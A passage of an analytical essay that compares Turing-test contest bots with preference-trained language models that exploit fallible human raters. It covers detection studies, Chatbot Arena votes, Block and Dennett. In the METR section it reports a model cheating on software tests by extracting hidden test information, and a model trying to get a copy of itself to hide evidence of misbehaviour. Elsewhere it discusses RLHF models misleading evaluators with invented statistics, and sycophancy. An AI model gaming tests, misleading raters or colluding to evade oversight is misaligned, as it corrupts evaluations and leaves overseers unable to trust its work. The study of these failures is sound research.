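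Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguished between the clues in a text and the judge's ability to use them. They collected short answers, written by people or a GPT model, to questions about stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors told human answers apart from GPT-4's 98 per cent of the time and from GPT-5's 93 per cent of the time.

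Over 3,800 people got worse at picking out the human answer as the models improved. On a scale where 0 is guessing, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5, while GPT-5 as a judge scored 2.01. People had relied on length, which was a good clue with GPT-4 because its answers were longer than the human ones. That difference mostly disappeared with GPT-5, and people made only modest use of the remaining clues. GPT-4 as a judge did worse than guessing because it took length as a sign of a human writer.

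### Contestants who judge each other

Walsh complained that the test rewards deception and proposed a different way to strengthen it. In his meta-Turing test, people and machines talk to one another, and everyone judges everyone else. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it can reliably identify the machines that people recognise as machines. It doesn't have to identify machines that fool people, because otherwise a program could lose its pass when someone replaced a rival with a better one.

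Requiring programs to pass as human as well as detect machines blocks some shortcuts. A program that only had to detect machines could ask everyone the same kind of standard reasoning puzzle, such as what is too big when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". Walsh expects people to notice such mechanical quizzing and judge the program to be a machine. He also warns that authors could enter weak programs to make their main entry look good, or have their programs collude.

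Walsh's proposal adds the demand that a machine identify other machines, but the machine still gains by deceiving people. The added demand looks much easier than it did in 2017. Current models can identify ELIZA every time, and a persona prompt gets them to pose as human. But the judges in these recent experiments only read text. Walsh's contestants would have to question a stranger while posing as human themselves, and a model that does each task well separately might make mistakes when it does both at once.

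Some of Walsh's smaller rules counter particular contest tricks more directly. An outsider would set a new topic at regular intervals, which would have kept Weintraub from relying on whimsy. Contestants would have to be college-educated adults or imitate them, which would have ruled out the 2014 bot that posed as a 13-year-old from Ukraine. Walsh also suggested 30-minute conversations, but the Finnish games lasted at least that long and the judges still did no better than chance.

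### Voters who became harder to please

People who vote on AI answers have also become stricter over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters there can choose one of two answers, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study used only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to update.

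For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 per cent. Across the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, and it rose in every pair. The rise remained after controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions and for changes to the website. Returning voters grew harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

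In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were fewer votes on a small set of models, so it was steady only from December 2023.

Chen and colleagues explain the split with a simple model. If the voter sees the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and will accept nothing below a threshold $r$, then

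$$\text{both are bad when } \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Raising the threshold $r$ turns more votes into rejections without changing which answer is better. If two answers have qualities of 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. Rejections would also increase if voters kept the same threshold but noticed more flaws, and we can't tell from the votes which happened.

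For preference training, the effect depends on which judgments developers collect. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices uses only the gaps between answers, so a general rise in standards should leave it mostly unaffected. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so a developer who combined such ratings from 2023 and 2024 would mix two standards, and older answers would look better than they were because more lenient people had rated them. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparison as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

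Stricter voters are not necessarily harder to fool. Chen and colleagues use the votes to define which model is stronger, so a stable ranking could reflect a consistent preference for flattery or confident errors. A voter may reject more dull answers than before and still prefer the flattering answer whenever they pick a winner.

### Helping the raters

Giving judges more time is the obvious remedy when they clearly had too little, as Wen's readers did, but it helps less when they don't know what to look for. In Hager and colleagues' data, longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge, and human accuracy stayed near chance at most lengths.

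Expertise helps if it is the right kind. The Finnish judges knew colloquial Finnish well, but they made mistakes because they assumed a model didn't. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, but had no advantage when asked to pick the human's answer or when the model was GPT-4. This suggests that raters who know a subject well may also need recent experience with the systems they rate, and that this experience goes out of date.

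Developers can also give raters a second model's critique of each answer. This is attractive because Opus 4.6 judged the same conversations correctly about 23 points more often than people did. But the critique's reasons, which are what a rater can check, may be unsound. GPT-5's explanations for its verdicts only partly matched the features that predicted those verdicts, while people judged less well but described their own reasons more accurately. Neither experiment gave people the model's comments, so the experiments don't show how much a critique would improve human ratings. If developers then trained the critic on raters' approval, it would have the same incentive to sound convincing as the model it was checking.

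### Checks that don't depend on opinion

When developers can test an answer automatically, they can do without the rater's opinion. Wen's team did this with some success by using a perfect reward. But a program can also pass an automatic test without doing the task.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

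METR's estimate depends on what it does with those attempts.

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. The tests ran automatically, but people still had to decide what counted as cheating. The same question came up in the 1991 contest over "whimsical conversation", and the entry was allowed to stand. METR usually counts such an exploit as a failure, but can do so only when someone detects it. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

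METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

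## Where hand-written scripts and learned optimization differ

METR could count a cheating attempt as a failure because its staff had their own idea of what each task was for. Weintraub's critics in 1991 also had their own idea of what the contest was for, but his program won because the rules gave the prize to whichever program the judges found most human. An obvious objection to treating contest bots as an early case of rater exploitation is therefore that their job was to mislead the judges. Several other differences also seem to count against the comparison.

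| | Contest bot | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading people | The task that the rules set | A side effect that developers don't want |
| Who means to mislead | The author | Usually nobody |
| Selection | A few entrants a year, plus the author's own revisions | A great many scored answers |
| Reach | Inputs that the author foresaw | New questions and ordinary users |
| Inspection | Anyone with the code can read the rules | Nobody can read a habit off the weights |
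| Ability | Little use outside the contest | Often more useful after training |
| The judge's attitude | Expects some partners to be programs in disguise | Mostly expects an attempt to help |

The point about the task looks decisive but turns out to be fairly weak. The differences in reach and ability hold up much better.

### Sponsor, rule and author

The contest had more than one objective, contrary to the objection's assumption. The sponsor's scientific aim differed from the ranking rule, and the entrants had aims of their own. Weintraub advertised his win, Hutchens wanted to show that a month's work was enough, and Whalen wanted to win without using non sequiturs. A program that fooled a judge did what the rules rewarded but may still have defeated the sponsor's purpose.

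Even the contest's purpose was unsettled. Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, told Shieber that people would learn little about AI from it for a long time but might learn something about social psychology. If that was the purpose, the eight false positives of 1991 were useful results and nobody gamed the contest. Shieber was unconvinced, because nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment and researchers had already written extensively about how people behave when they talk through computers.

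Preference training also has several levels of objective, and Wen and colleagues distinguish three in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, such as a correct program. The human reward is what people with limited time approve. The training reward is an easily computed substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model. Loebner's stated aim corresponds to the oracle reward, and the judges' average ranking corresponds to the human reward. The contests' closest equivalent to a training reward was a script author's guess about what judges would like.

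Preference training has no clear counterpart to Weintraub's wish to win. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, and one can describe this without assuming that the model wants approval.

The objection is right that contest bots kept to the rules, but specification gaming doesn't require breaking a rule. The boat that circled for points kept to the rules too. The real difference is that a language model can earn approval by being right, while a contest bot could succeed with a judge only if the judge made a mistake.

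Contest organisers also knew which partners were human, so they could count the judges' errors the same day. Developers usually have no such record of the correct answers, so Wen and colleagues had to choose tasks that came with one. For the passage questions, the correct answer was the one that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit, so this standard was also a human judgment, made with more time. For a request such as advice on a quarrel, even experts with plenty of time may disagree, which makes it hard to tell whether a pleasing answer has exploited the judge's errors.

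### Misleading with and without intent

Weintraub programmed typing errors because he expected judges to draw a false conclusion from them. This is deception in the ordinary sense of acting to create a false belief, which nobody did in Wen's experiments.

Wen and colleagues sort earlier studies by whether the researchers deliberately pushed a model towards bad behaviour and whether the model misled people. The racing boat's behaviour was accidental and misled nobody. The same was true of a 2017 summarising program trained on a word-overlap score called ROUGE. Its summaries were barely readable, so their flaws were obvious. The sleeper agent's bad behaviour was intentional. Wen and colleagues present their own study as the missing combination, in which ordinary training unintentionally produced a model that misled people.

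A behaviour can also persist because it creates false beliefs, even if nobody intends it to. A hoverfly's stripes, for example, keep birds away because birds take it for a wasp. The trained model's invented statistics fit this description when the reward came from people's verdicts. The reward model learned to score highly arguments similar to those people had found convincing, and training made such arguments more common. The tangled programs fit less well, because the programming reward depended on two easy tests and not on anyone's beliefs, so misleading evaluators was a by-product.

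Shieber could ask Weintraub how to catch his program and get an honest answer, but a trained model has no author who knows its tricks. The probe that detected deliberate sabotage failed to detect unintended errors. Some cases fall in between. MegaHAL learned its sentences from text, and researchers using persona prompts told the model to deceive but let it write every line.

Calling a model's behavior unintended also becomes a weaker excuse over time. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, Sharma and colleagues had already published evidence that raters' choices reward agreement. OpenAI clearly didn't want a flattering model, but it could have foreseen that a reward based on users' clicks might produce one. Unlike a script's author, who knows that the program will mislead people, a model's developer may only be in a position to know it.

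### How much selection?

Optimization pressure can be measured by how far selection moves a distribution. For the best of $N$ candidates, this has an exact answer that depends only on $N$, provided there are no ties. Let $U$ be the share of the pool that scores no higher than a given candidate. For a random candidate, $U$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, values near 1 are more common, with density $N U^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

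$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step follows because the winner's $\log U$ averages $-1/N$. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Selection | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Best of 3 (the 1992 Loebner contest) | 0.43 nats |
| Best of 6 (the 1991 contest) | 0.96 nats |
| Best of 27 (Meta's private versions on Chatbot Arena) | 2.33 nats |
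| Best of 60,000 (the largest test by Gao and colleagues) | 10.0 nats |

With 0.96 nats, a typical winner is about 2.6 times as likely to come from the selection as from a random draw, and with 2.33 nats, about ten times as likely. This selection pressure fell in the contest's second year, when the field shrank from six programs to three. Weintraub won again, with "men vs. women" as his topic, and Shieber remarked that bigger springs had prevailed.

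These figures are only a rough guide because the entrants were not a random sample. Programmers chose to enter, and their programs had little in common. PC Therapist also won four of the first five contests, so adding up the years would count the same choice several times.

The size of a divergence also doesn't measure how varied the pool is. Meta's versions probably resembled each other much more than the 1991 programs did, so 2.33 nats of selection among them may have changed less than 0.96 nats did in Boston. If Singh and colleagues had entered 27 identical copies of their model instead of two, picking the best would also have counted as 2.33 nats, even though only luck would have separated the copies.

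The calculation also leaves out the author's own work, which was probably the larger part of the optimization. Suppose an author writes ten drafts of each of 500 replies and keeps the best. Each choice contributes about 1.4 nats, so the whole script adds up to about 700, while the contest contributes less than one. But the author is choosing what they think judges will like. That guess plays the role of the reward model and can be wrong in similar ways. Whalen expected judges to take up the cleaner's story about the missing radio, but they preferred their own topics.

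Script authors had very little feedback to correct such guesses. Each judge in 1991 ranked eight partners, which amounts to 28 comparisons, so ten judges made 280, only 150 of which compared one program with another. Wen's general reward model was trained on 38,716 votes, and Singh and colleagues collected records of about two million Arena comparisons. The reward models of Gao and colleagues were almost useless with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which the Loebner Prize would have needed more than seven years to collect at 280 a year.

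The numbers make the learning system look somewhat better than it is, because a person learns far more from one comparison than a reward model does. Hutchens could read a transcript, see that a program had printed the same line three times, and write a rule against it.

Developers can also increase the pressure without collecting more feedback, by raising $\beta$ or $N$. But Shapira and colleagues write that pressure can amplify a bias, not create one. Both processes therefore depend on a weakness that the judges already have. A script's author has to notice that weakness to exploit it, while a training algorithm needs only a slight tendency in the scores.

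### New questions and new people

A hand-written script contains answers to the inputs its author foresaw. For everything else, it needs replies that fit any input, such as HeX's "it's your business, mate!" A trained model can write a relevant reply to a new question, but its learned habits can carry over to that reply. If it has learned to support weak claims with invented figures, it can do so whether the topic is open-access journals or a medicine.

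Both kinds of system can use tricks that work on new judges. HeX's tricks came from transcripts of earlier contests and worked on the judges of 1996. In Wen's study, the trained model's wrong answers persuaded evaluators who had not supplied the training reward. Wen and colleagues think this is harder than exploiting the reward itself, because training adjusts the model to the reward but never to those evaluators' verdicts. It is also more harmful, because when a model exploits only the reward, people can see the bad output, such as the unreadable summaries, and reject it.

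The most important difference is therefore that a learned habit can spread across subjects. Such a habit also reaches far more people. A trick in the 1991 contest reached ten judges on one afternoon. Weintraub sold his program and others put theirs online, but few people relied on them for answers. Users encounter an assistant's habits while doing other things, often when nobody is checking.

### Reading a script and testing a network

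In principle, anyone can find the typing-error routine in a script and delete it, while a network's learned behavior is spread across billions of parameters. But readable code helped mainly the author. Shieber and Discover's reporter had to guess how Weintraub's program worked without seeing its code.

Trained models are harder to read than hand-written scripts but easier to test. Shapira and colleagues could tell from reward scores which way best-of-$N$ selection would shift a model's behavior, without interpreting its weights. Wen and colleagues could ask a model the same questions before and after training. By contrast, nobody could rerun the 1996 contest without the knock-knock jokes to see how they had affected the judges.

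Such tests reveal only the problems that someone thinks to test for, and OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update. But a person reading HeX's rules would have come across the insults without looking for them.

### Why training helps and contests didn't

Preference training often improves a model even when the raters are fallible. The simulated robot's backflip and Chandna and colleagues' rerun with the full stories both showed this.

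The contests seem to have produced little by comparison. In a foreword to the book by Epstein and colleagues, Dennett gives them some credit for bringing "important and unanticipated observations into the light". This is fair, since much of the material for this comparison came from the contests. But those observations mostly concern how people judge machines, and the bots gained little ability that was useful elsewhere.

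Humanness contests rewarded tricks partly because of the judges, but also because the programs of the 1990s had no understanding for judges to select, so even good judges could only choose one set of tricks over another. A language model's candidate answers usually include some correct ones, and raters who are right more often than not will favour them.

This suggests that the comparison is closest when a model cannot find the right answer, as in the original passage experiment, which used cut-off stories.

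### Block's machine

A program that wins by exploiting judges may still understand the conversation. The philosopher Ned Block, a referee in the judges' room in 1991, had argued ten years earlier in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of good conversation could settle whether a program understands. He first points out that judges may accept a mindless program, or reject an intelligent one because its style seems mechanical. Whether a program fools them depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and Block thinks it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on such things.

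He therefore removes the judge by supposing that we could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's opinion. Intelligence in conversation might then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The word "capacity" allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid.

Block then describes a machine that meets this definition. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each remark from the interrogator, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He concludes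 that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build this machine. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation would have $10^{90}$ branches, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because he is arguing about what intelligence is.

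HeX was a tiny fragment of such a machine. When it told its knock-knock joke, the wit was Hutchens's. But Block argues that a machine's intelligence doesn't belong to its makers merely because they built it. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents.

A language model is not a stored list of conversations, and nobody wrote its replies in advance, so Block's example shows neither that it lacks intelligence nor that it has it. Block says that his machine lacks a "richness" of processing but admits that he cannot say exactly what this is. He also describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other. Some critics would say that a language model similarly passes on what people wrote in its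 training text. This seems true of a joke it has memorised, but much less true of its answer to a new question.

### Dennett's defence

Dennett thought the Turing test itself was sound. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, summarises Dennett's 1985 essay as concluding that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", but that weakened versions are everywhere. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it indisputable whether the ball went in when that would otherwise be a delicate judgment.

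A humanness contest is only as hard as its judges make it, and in 1991 the committee that Dennett chaired made it easier by limiting the judges' topics and banning the questions most likely to expose a program. We can learn much about a machine from a judge's mistake only if the machine's text contained no clues for the judge to miss, and Zhao and colleagues found that even GPT-5's answers still contained some.

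Block and Dennett disagree about what ideal behaviour would prove, but neither view gives much support to the contest results. The contest bots needed weak judges, unlike Block's machine, which would fool a perfect one.

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, draw on a different reading of Turing, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in which intelligence depends partly on the observer, as colour does. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. Sugawara and Tsugita conclude that passing a test is evidence of understanding but does not define it.

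Rater exploitation is clearest for qualities that do not depend on anyone's reaction, such as whether a program works. Raters can all be wrong about that, but they can hardly all be wrong about whether a joke is funny, because that depends almost entirely on whether most people find it funny.

### Does exploiting judges exclude understanding?

Charles Platt, the moody human confederate of 1994, played to the judges' expectations and also understood what they typed. A contestant can therefore exploit the judges and still understand the conversation, but the exploitation makes success weaker evidence of understanding.

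Suppose 90 per cent of programs with understanding would pass a test, and 5 per cent of programs without it would pass if nobody had prepared them. A pass then multiplies the odds that a program has understanding by 18. If programmers study the judges until half of the programs without understanding can pass, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.8.

*The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a system built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be strong evidence of intelligence. But the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be designed by people for the test.

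GPT-4.5 only partly fits that prediction. It won most of its games only with a persona, but OpenAI built it as a general model, and even without a persona it beat a person in over a third of its games.

### Expecting a trick

Contest judges know that some of their partners are programs trying to pass as people. Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long when they were trying to explore what it could do. Raters and users seldom probe an assistant this way, so they may be easier to mislead.

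The contrast is weaker for the 1991 contest, whose rules made judges such as San Martino act more like ordinary users than interrogators. The 1995 judges were closer to interrogators.

The evaluators in Wen's study were not very trusting either. Their task was to decide whether an answer was correct, and their pay depended on it. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who were fully confident earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Although they were looking for mistakes, the evaluators still approved many of the trained model's wrong answers, often with high confidence, because the mistakes were hard to see.

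Suspicion also causes errors. It led judges to mistake Cynthia Clay for a program, and a rater who distrusts every fluent argument will mark down some good ones. Users of an assistant face a further difficulty. A contest judge has to decide whether the partner is human, but these users already know they are talking to a program. They need to decide whether its answer is true, and they have often come to the assistant because they cannot tell.
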